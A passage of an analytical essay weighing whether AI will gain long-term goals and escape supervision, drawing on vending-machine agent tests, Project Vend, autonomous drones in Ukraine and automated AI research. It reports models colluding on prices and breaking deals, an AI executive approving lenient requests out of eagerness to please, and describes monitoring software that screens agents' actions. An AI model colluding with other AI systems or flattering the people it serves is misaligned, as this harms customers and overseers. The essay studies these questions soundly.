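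Edelman accepted in the discussion that this might be the essay's weakest point, and that good evidence on intelligence and long-range strategy is very hard to find. He kept a more modest claim, that even if cleverer chief executives run companies better, advice from short-term AI may provide the same benefit.

### Taking the short-term parts out

Even if someone builds a far-sighted system that outperforms everything else, Barak and Edelman think it may be possible to extract its useful parts without its long-term goals. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning. Some of its components inspired improvements in Stockfish, a chess engine that wasn't trained that way, and Stockfish's latest version could then beat engines like AlphaZero.

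The example is a weak one, because Stockfish's programmers borrowed ideas and didn't cut a module out of AlphaZero. Chess engines also have only short-term goals by Barak and Edelman's definition, so there was no long-term goal to leave behind. In the discussion, Edelman agreed that extraction would more likely than not be extremely hard, and Barak called it very much an open question. Barak thought the main problem might turn out to be the reverse, keeping systems with short-term training from developing long-term goals by accident. (Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had objected that they could.)

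Kosoy also argued that even short-term goals can be hard to specify. A program that finds a security flaw can prove it by breaking in. But nobody has an equally clear test for whether a city's defences against a new disease are foolproof, so a short-term AI told to design them might produce defences that only look good.

### Does competition reward patience?

A far-sighted system could also get ahead by saving more than its rivals, even if it predicts no better than they do. Barak and Edelman don't discuss this possibility. Kosoy's point about resources is similar, though she was talking about planning rather than saving.

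Take two savers who start with equal wealth and earn the same return of 5% a year. One discounts the future at 1% a year and the other at 4%. If their utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction, the best plan for each is to spend a share of their wealth every year equal to their discount rate. The patient saver's wealth then grows at 4% a year and the impatient saver's at 1%. After a century the ratio between them is

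e^((0.04 − 0.01) × 100) = e³ ≈ 20

But after ten years, the patient saver is only about 35% richer. Companies and armies choose their systems over much less than a century, so this kind of selection would have little effect on what they buy.

This advantage also depends on secure property. If there were a 3% chance each year that someone would confiscate everything the patient saver owned, the expected advantage would disappear. A patient company also has to survive the wait. If it invests for returns in ten years, it can run out of money in the second year, perhaps because a less patient rival has cut its prices.

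Above all, the system must own the wealth or control how much of it gets spent. An AI that manages a pension fund doesn't become richer when the fund does, and the trustees decide how much to pay out. Patient trustees can tell the AI to reinvest, and it will carry out their long-term plan without having a distant goal of its own. Patience would favour far-sighted AI systems in particular only if the law let them hold property, or if their owners stopped deciding how much to save and spend.

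### What has changed in training since 2022

Barak and Edelman also had a technical reason for expecting AI to do best at short-term work. In reinforcement learning, a system that is rewarded only at the end of a long task has to reach the end to learn. If each step has a chance d of leading to a dead end, the chance of completing H steps is (1−d)ᴴ. With d at 5%, a system completes 10 steps about 60% of the time and 100 steps about 0.6% of the time, so it needs around 170 attempts at the 100-step task for each success it can learn from.

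They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. This premise is out of date. Developers now use it to train language models on coding and other tasks, and METR's task horizons have reached about half a day. This may have become possible because a model that has already learned a lot from text makes far fewer fatal mistakes. Under the formula, if d falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 37%.

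Other parts of the argument have held up better. The chance of success still falls exponentially with length. Barak and Edelman also noted that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which is impossible in most of the real world. Programmers can also reset software, where agents have improved so much, but a company can't rerun a ten-year strategy many times to find the version that works best.

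They also expected models to acquire most of their abilities before being put to work. They estimated that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year. At that rate, a model trained on a trillion tokens has taken in about 500,000 years' worth. (The essay gives 5 million years, which seems to be a mistake.) Barak keeps this view in his later "forklift" essay.

In the 2022 discussion, Barak predicted that an AI able to work alone for long periods would consist of pieces that each made progress a human could understand. A self-driving car, for example, would cross America by completing many short stretches. Its developers wouldn't train it by repeatedly sending it out from New York and rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. Today's coding agents partly fit this prediction, since they work in short, readable steps, but training often rewards them for whether the finished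 program works.

### Shops run by AI

Several experiments have put AI in charge of a small business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent operates a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent sets prices, orders stock, handles failed deliveries and refund demands, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Epoch AI says that even the top models make only a small fraction of that.

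In a later version, three models ran competing machines on the same simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began to coordinate their prices, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This can't be compared with the $63,000 because the models were taking customers from one another.

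Running a vending machine business for a year requires little distant planning, because an agent that restocked sensibly and made a good profit each week would do well over the whole year. The year mostly tests whether an agent can keep doing sensible things without losing track. Even keeping the price agreement takes only a little patience. Suppose each seller makes $20 a day at the agreed price, while one who undercuts the others makes $35 on the first day and $10 a day after they retaliate. With a daily discount factor γ, keeping the agreement is better when 20/(1−γ) > 35 + 10γ/(1−γ), or γ > 0.6. At γ = 0.6, the effective horizon is two and a half days.

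Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a real shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, an AI shopkeeper called Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The shop's full history would have been too long for Claudius to take in at once, so Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Over some months, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure for new requests that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before making an offer.

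This phase also had an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Cash. A separate agent that designed and sold merchandise was more successful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly defined role.

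Barak and Edelman would have predicted most of this. Checklists and specialised roles helped, while the AI executive, Cash, contributed little, and the agents still needed a lot of human support. But Cash failed because it ran on the same model as Claudius and was too eager to please, not because of chaos or the difficulty of forecasting far ahead. Later models may not be so eager to please. Anthropic also didn't compare Cash with a human manager who had AI advisers, which is the comparison Barak and Edelman care about.

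Forecasting contests could come closer to testing their argument, because they allow direct comparisons between AI systems, people and simple rules. The most informative result would be how each system's lead over a simple rule changes as the questions move from next week to next year to next decade. But most contest questions cover the coming weeks or months, where Barak and Edelman already expect AI to do well. Five-year forecasts made in 2026 can't be scored until 2031, and using questions about past events doesn't solve the problem, because the answers may be in a model's training data.

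## Military systems cut off from their operators

A robot out of radio contact is the standard example of a machine that has to act alone. Unlike a shopkeeping agent, it can't message anyone and wait for an answer when it gets into trouble.

Militaries have two reasons to let machines act on their own, which writers often conflate. The operator may react too slowly, or jamming, distance or water may have cut off contact. An operator who is too slow to direct a weapon can still monitor it and switch it off, which is impossible without contact. Lost contact is therefore the harder case for anyone who expects people to keep supervising AI.

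### Seconds to decide

An operator of Israel's Iron Dome may not have time to judge every incoming rocket. The system's radar tracks a rocket, its computer predicts where the rocket will land, and the battery prepares an interceptor only if that place is worth defending. The operator has seconds to override the system. In Sderot, an Israeli town next to Gaza, people get about 15 seconds' warning. If 20 rockets arrive together, an operator who needs three seconds to judge each one can judge only five in that time.

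Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he traced automated air and missile defence back to at least the 1980s. American warships have an automatic mode that people can activate when missiles may come from several directions at once. He said that forces haven't used such modes widely in war, and that there have been accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

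The need for speed is a strong reason to let a weapon act without human involvement during an attack, as Omohundro expected when he used missile defence as an example, but a weak reason to let it act alone for long. The crew are usually on the same ship or near the same launcher, and they can change the settings or turn the system off between attacks.

### What a machine must do alone

A machine that has lost contact with its operators has to find its way, recognise its target, judge whether its orders still make sense, and stop at the right time.

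Navigation is the easiest of these. If a jammer blocks satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its own motion, but errors accumulate. A drone that misjudges its speed by half a metre per second is 30 metres off after a minute and 1.8 kilometres off after an hour. Some Ukrainian drones avoid this by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian news report relaying Business Insider.

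Recognising targets is harder, and the difficulty depends on where the machine is searching. Suppose a drone searches an area with 20 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises 90% of the military trucks and mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for military ones. It will pick out 18 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, so about a third of its targets will be civilian. Further behind the front, where there might be only five military trucks among 1,000 civilian vehicles, about two-thirds of the same software's targets would be civilian.

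A machine can judge whether its orders still apply only if it has been given their purpose, which soldiers call the commander's intent. For example, an officer might order a robot to blow up a bridge at dawn so that enemy tanks can't cross. If the tanks cross during the night and the officer's own side then needs the bridge for a counterattack, following the intent would mean leaving it standing, even though the order was to destroy it.

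A U.S. Army article describes research on robots of the second kind. Stuart Young of the Army Research Laboratory expects robots to work in scattered groups against enemies who can severely disrupt communications. The soldiers beside them may be out of touch with their own superiors and too busy fighting to steer a robot. So he wants robots that can carry out an order without being told exactly how, remember how they got past unfamiliar obstacles, and understand slang and half-finished sentences. Their decisions should be reasonable and within the commander's intent, but needn't always be the best possible. He has in mind jobs such as reconnaissance, clearing routes, guarding a perimeter and moving supplies.

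This research was aimed at equipment the Army hoped to have in the future. At the time, the Army's ground robots worked under close supervision on tasks such as removing explosives, and Young said they were too slow to keep up with soldiers.

Weapons that stay dangerous after their operators lose control of them are an old problem. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and it prohibits torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. A timer or a geographic boundary can similarly stop a drone. But neither helps if the war ends, or a school bus arrives, before the drone reaches its limit.

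Even a machine that can do all this may not be much use. In 2019, the military technology publication C4ISRNET reported that Brandon Tseng, whose company Shield AI makes software for flying in jammed areas, wanted to go from 50 soldiers supporting one robot to one person supporting 50. The reporter objected that a scout is at best a liability if it can reach a jammed area but can't send back what it finds, and that an armed robot needs more human control than a scout. The first objection is a little too strong, because a scout could fly home with its recordings. The war in Ukraine has tested the second objection.

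### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In late 2025, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were in use at the front, that people steered most of them remotely, and that the drones weren't cooperating in any real way.

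Remote control tends to fail near the target, where the enemy puts jammers. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the operator's when it reaches the drone. Hills and buildings also block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

The main response has been target lock, which UNIAN says many Ukrainian drones now have. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the video or the controls. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so it may fly without operator control only briefly. Recognition is also much easier, because the software only has to follow an object that a person has already chosen.

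How much this helps is hard to establish. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of seven. These are broad estimates, not trial results, and crews may well save the better drones for easier targets. Even half that improvement would be enough to make armies want target lock.

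Reports of drones that choose their own targets are less consistent. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that experts told the BBC the Hornet drone can identify and track targets after it is launched towards a designated area. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes said Ukraine could send hundreds of them towards an approximate area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto whatever Russian equipment they found.

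UNIAN's source, Dmytro Zhluktenko, describes the Hornet differently. He is a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says the Hornet stays connected to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and that target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the connection. He adds that every system on the battlefield still has a person in the loop to a considerable degree. Both accounts may be right, since Brown was describing what the Hornet can do and Zhluktenko was describing how crews use it.

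In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones hidden in trucks. Ukraine said drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed themselves on detecting a target. If so, software made the last decision, but people had chosen the airfields and planned the routes in advance. Ukraine's official claims are difficult to check. It said the operation had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20.

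Experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* say that AI already helps select targets in long-range attacks on Russian supply lines, but one expects operators to remain for at least the medium term. He would have an operator guide the drone to the right area before it starts searching, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might develop a fault and endanger civilians or its own side.

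Weapons that search an area on their own are older than this war. Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, was the main one in use until about 2015. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, written two years into the full-scale war, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) counted at least 24 models of these loitering munitions across 16 countries, with targets that had widened from radars to vehicles and people. They complain that governments and manufacturers are vague about whether anyone has used the fully autonomous modes in combat. They also think "human-in-the-loop" is losing its meaning, because it can now describe someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. Target lock is better because the operator at least sees the target.

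### Keeping the operator connected

Russia and Ukraine also defeat jamming without making drones more autonomous, by steering them through a cable. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre, about as thick as fishing line, and lets it out as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre as light, which jammers can't interfere with and hills don't block. The drone also sends no radio signals that might reveal its approach. Russian units began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, notably around Kursk, and Ukraine soon did the same.

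American TOW anti-tank missiles have trailed control wires since 1970, and many torpedoes trail a wire back to the submarine that fired them.

The fibre-optic drone is probably the best military example for critics who think autonomy has cheaper substitutes. Its operator sees a clear picture until impact, so she can recognise a civilian or call off the attack in the last second. With target lock, she may lose that chance just when the target comes into clear view.

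But a cable limits how far a drone can fly. Suppose the fibre and its spool weigh 100 grams per kilometre. Ten kilometres of cable then weigh 1 kilogram, which a small attack drone can carry if its warhead is smaller. Reaching Brown's target area, 160 kilometres away, would take 16 kilograms of cable. The cable can also catch on trees or break. If the chance of that is 2% for each kilometre, 82% of cables survive a 10-kilometre flight and 4% survive a 160-kilometre one. Each drone on a cable also needs its own operator, so cables don't help an army that is short of people.

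Over longer distances, an army can use radio relays. On flat ground, a drone flying at 10 metres drops out of sight of a 5-metre mast after about 19 kilometres, but a relay drone at 1,000 metres can keep it in sight up to about 124 kilometres away. To resist jamming, radios can hop between frequencies and directional antennas can reject signals from the jammer's direction. Satellite links reach further still and combine well with a little autonomy. The Hornet's satellite link gives the operator control for nearly the whole flight, and software handles the dive.

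Sometimes a military can strike a target without an operator or an intelligent machine. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reported in December that Russian guided bombs had become much more accurate during the year despite Ukrainian jamming. The researchers credited modernised satellite technology, not AI. A bomb flying to the fixed coordinates of a building rarely needs to adapt.

Operators have fewer ways to communicate with vehicles underwater. Seawater absorbs most radio waves, and the very low frequencies that reach a submerged submarine can carry only a little text at a time. Sound travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so an acoustic command takes ten seconds to reach a vehicle 15 kilometres away, and the enemy can hear it too.

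The military evidence for step 2 depends on how far the machine is from its operator. Near the front, control by cable is a good alternative to autonomy. Deep behind enemy lines or under the sea, a machine that can act alone has a clear advantage. Autonomy also helps where one person must oversee many machines, which matters a great deal to Ukraine because its army is smaller than Russia's.

### Submarines and the Dead Hand

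Long before AI, navies dealt with lost contact by putting a trusted person on board. Each British submarine that carries nuclear missiles has a sealed letter from the prime minister in its safe, with instructions for the commander in case an attack has destroyed the government. The crew can fire without a code from London, because a submarine that needed one couldn't retaliate after London was destroyed.

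Delegation of this kind nearly failed in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow. Its captain reportedly thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but by most accounts a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Nobody on board could check whether the situation their orders had assumed still existed, and Young's robots would have the same problem.

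The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders before they could respond. According to the journalist David Hoffman's reconstruction, the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. The system would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground, and check whether it could still reach the high command. If there had been explosions and nobody answered, the authority to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the system they built left the decision to the officers.

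Perimeter is evidence against the simple argument that military systems will be made autonomous if they might lose contact with their operators. The pressure to automate it was very strong, but its designers still included a bunker and a crew. They had good reason to keep people involved. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Scharre doubts that an AI would have done as well. There are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train it on, and AI systems often do badly in situations that their training didn't cover.

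But these precedents don't apply to cheap drones. A nuclear submarine has room for a commander, and a mistake aboard one could kill millions. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can't carry an officer, and an army that loses thousands of drones a week will tolerate many more mistakes.

### Scharre on speed and arms races

Scharre expects competition to push people out of the decision loop eventually, though he thinks it will take decades. Senior American officers mostly want people to keep control, and armies are conservative about new ways of fighting, as cavalry officers were about tanks. But armies eventually adopt what works on the battlefield. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking about rivals who "go to Terminators" and make worse decisions faster. An army facing such rivals might have to speed up its own decisions even if it didn't want to.

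He imagines swarms of thousands of drones on each side, adapting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. People could change the general instructions but not the individual moves. He fears a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate as suddenly as trading programs have crashed stock markets. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but armies at war have no outside authority that can make them pause.

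Scharre disputes the common claim that militaries are in an AI arms race, because AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He calls their rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the military that best works out how to use technology that everyone can get wins.

The budget figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because software is cheap to copy. Adding target lock to 100,000 drones might cost less than one fighter aircraft and still change how an army fights. Scharre also warns of an "arms race in speed", so his doubt is about spending, not competitive pressure. His view is compatible with step 3, but with slower adoption than the phrase "arms race" suggests. Target lock combines human and machine control. *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume that Williams and Scharre edited, includes a chapter arguing that the best solutions do this and that high autonomy isn't necessarily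 desirable for many tasks.

The Pentagon is trying to adopt autonomous systems faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still only a concept and that the plan is to establish it by October 2027. The Army wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems in service by the 2028 financial year. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new internal deadlines. These plans show the Pentagon's direction, but the office in charge covers unmanned systems in general, many of which still have remote operators.

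### What the rules allow

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners want a stricter standard, usually "meaningful human control".

Under the directive's 2012 version, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost its link, it could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. A weapon locked onto such a target would satisfy that rule, but a drone that searched an area for trucks would count as fully autonomous and normally need approval from senior officials. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get further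 instructions. The US military can therefore lawfully use these weapons only on limited missions, even if their software could do more.

In June 2026, the president told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV that month, reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. There is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions.

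Bloomberg also found that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new version predicts that AI will begin initiating actions itself, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is almost exactly the reasoning behind step 3. But it is a prediction in a chapter about the future, and the same document warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

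International rules on autonomous weapons have advanced very little. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to support further talks. Governments have also been negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate that runs to 2026. Those talks work by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called again for a ban in the summer of 2026. That July, Kritski and Almeida (2026) wrote in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that there was still no global control on such weapons, and that neither Washington nor Beijing was prepared to slow down.

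### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US military was already using Anthropic's models on its classified networks, but the company's contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "any lawful use" of the models, and Anthropic's chief executive refused this demand on 26 February.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and says that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He objects to using fully autonomous weapons now because today's AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. He says that Anthropic offered to help with research on reliability and that the Pentagon didn't accept.

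Anthropic refused to supply AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but a Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW said the military had no wish to develop them. The Pentagon's view was that a private company shouldn't be able to constrain military action.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The courts have disagreed about whether he could do it:

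- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "illegal and baseless", as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.
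- On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

In this case the seller wanted to restrict the product and the customer objected, the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect in civilian markets. Both sides said they wanted human involvement and disagreed about who should have the power to insist on it, so the dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon was about to field weapons without supervision. Anthropic's refusal is only partly deliberate prevention in the sense of step 5, because a weapon that can't reliably tell friend from enemy doesn't work.

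### How far ahead does a mission reach?

None of these cases requires a goal months away. The time out of contact varies enormously, as a few examples show:

| System | Who chooses the target | Time out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Drone on a fibre-optic cable | The operator | None |
| Drone with target lock | The operator | Seconds |
| Hornet, as Brown describes it | Software, in an area that people chose | Possibly an hour or more |
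| Captor mine | Software, at a place that people chose | Months |

The Captor was an American Cold War mine that lay on the seabed, listened for a hostile submarine and then released a torpedo. It could be left alone for months, but like a thermostat, it only compared what it detected with a stored pattern. Since the Second World War, designers have also fitted some naval mines with counters that let a set number of ships pass before the mine explodes, so that a minesweeper may declare the channel safe too early. Such a mine only counts ships, though it can seem patient because its designer planned the delay.

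Commander's intent comes closer to a distant goal, because a robot that understands the purpose of its order has a goal beyond the order itself. American soldiers learn the intent of the commanders one and two levels above them. For a robot in a squad, those are the leaders of a platoon and a company, whose operations usually last hours or days. Generals and their staffs set goals that reach months ahead, and they normally have working communications and time to discuss a plan. The Pentagon is building AI agents for headquarters too, and Anthropic says that the military uses Claude for operational planning. If military AI acquires distant goals, this seems more likely to happen at headquarters than in a drone over a jammed battlefield, and headquarters is also where a person can most easily stay in the loop.

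The best counterexample would be a machine on a long voyage with few weapons. The US Navy has been developing Orca, an uncrewed submarine meant to operate for months. Suppose a vehicle like it had one torpedo and a 90-day patrol, and met one ship a day, with a value anywhere from 0 to 1 and every value equally likely. It should fire only if the ship is worth more than it can expect by waiting. With one day left after today, waiting is worth 0.5. If waiting is worth V with n days left, then with n + 1 days left it is worth

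(1 + V²)/2

This gives about 0.85 with nine days left and 0.98 with 89 days left. On the first day, the vehicle should let almost every ship go and wait for a better target, which might be three months away.

When ammunition is scarce and a patrol is long, planning ahead can be valuable even for a vehicle that is out of contact with its operators. But the navy could calculate on shore the thresholds for using ammunition and load them as a table, so the vehicle would only have to look up the threshold for that day. If conditions at sea changed too much for a table to be useful, the navy would have a reason to put the planning on board. Even then, the goal would end with the patrol, and gathering resources for the next patrol would not help the vehicle achieve it.

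## Programs that run their own research

Research is the most promising place to look for an agent that has to plan for itself, and for longer than a submarine patrol lasts. A navy can work out a submarine's firing thresholds on shore because it knows what choices the vehicle will face. Nobody can work out a research programme's choices in advance, because each result changes which experiment is worth running next.

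### Waiting for the researcher

Suppose each experiment takes six hours and its result determines the next one. A researcher who works from nine to five can start one experiment at nine, read the result at three, and start another, whose result she reads the next morning. She completes ten a week. A program that read the results and chose the next experiment itself would complete 28 by running day and night, so 50 experiments would take it less than two weeks instead of five.

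The gap depends on the experiments. If each one takes two weeks because cells have to grow, a day's wait for the researcher lengthens it by only 7%. If the 50 experiments don't depend on one another, she can start them all at once. If the laboratory is short of computing power, a waiting project wastes little computing time, because other projects use the machines in the meantime.

At Anthropic, people seem to limit how fast agents work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that an internal study the company published in October 2026 found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Yet by August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves.

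A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. Someone running 30 agents takes 150 minutes to attend to each one once, so each agent works a fifth of the time, and together they do six hours of work per hour. Running seven agents would keep that person just as busy and produce the same total work, but each project would move more than four times as fast. So some of the waiting comes from how many agents people choose to run, not from the checking itself.

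The time it takes to read the results is also a limit. Anthropic estimated that in some teams, reading all the output from these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to the Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same problem with code, where human review had become the slowest step.

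### The intern and the index

The companies themselves are the source of most figures on automated AI research, and they also sell agents.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could meet it while failing at most tasks of that length. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher, also supervised by humans, by March 2028.

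By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system or stop.

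The agents also needed help with longer jobs. OpenAI had another AI agent classify the outcomes, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. By Naam's reading of the company's chart, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, which suggests that the word "intern" overstates their ability.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is AL4, where a person gives a general instruction and then oversees the AI as it does most of the task. More than 90% of the work is at AL4 or at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None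 of the work that Anthropic measured has reached AL5, where a system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

Anthropic did the rating itself, using its own models and internal records such as Slack messages. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as generous rating. But the line between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgment, and if a lot of work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of it above.

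People can supervise a task at AL4 without reading what the agent does. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Monitoring software checks every action before the agent takes it. Of the roughly one billion decisions the company analysed from that month, the software blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those are passed to a person.

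### How good is AI at choosing what to do next?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that models' success rate on CORE-Bench had risen from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. In this test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results.

Deciding what to study is harder to test. Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the step a human chose. According to a summary by gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Even so, Anthropic thought people were still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

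These findings are compatible, because a researcher can choose well at each step and still be pursuing a method that can't work. She may pick the best available way to improve it every day for a month, but not be good at giving methods up.

### Two papers, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the answers weren't on the internet. An agent tried to answer each question from scratch, and one of the original paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, reviewed the result.

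One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data that a model for tables receives in use have drifted from the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, a separate budget for experiments and unrestricted web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments badly chosen and the writing almost impossible to understand, though the agents' first ideas had resembled the reviewers' own.

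The agents' records show how the projects went wrong. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly based on results from small artificial datasets. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline but never found a new approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that nothing of the kind would work.

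The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. As the days went by, they forgot instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

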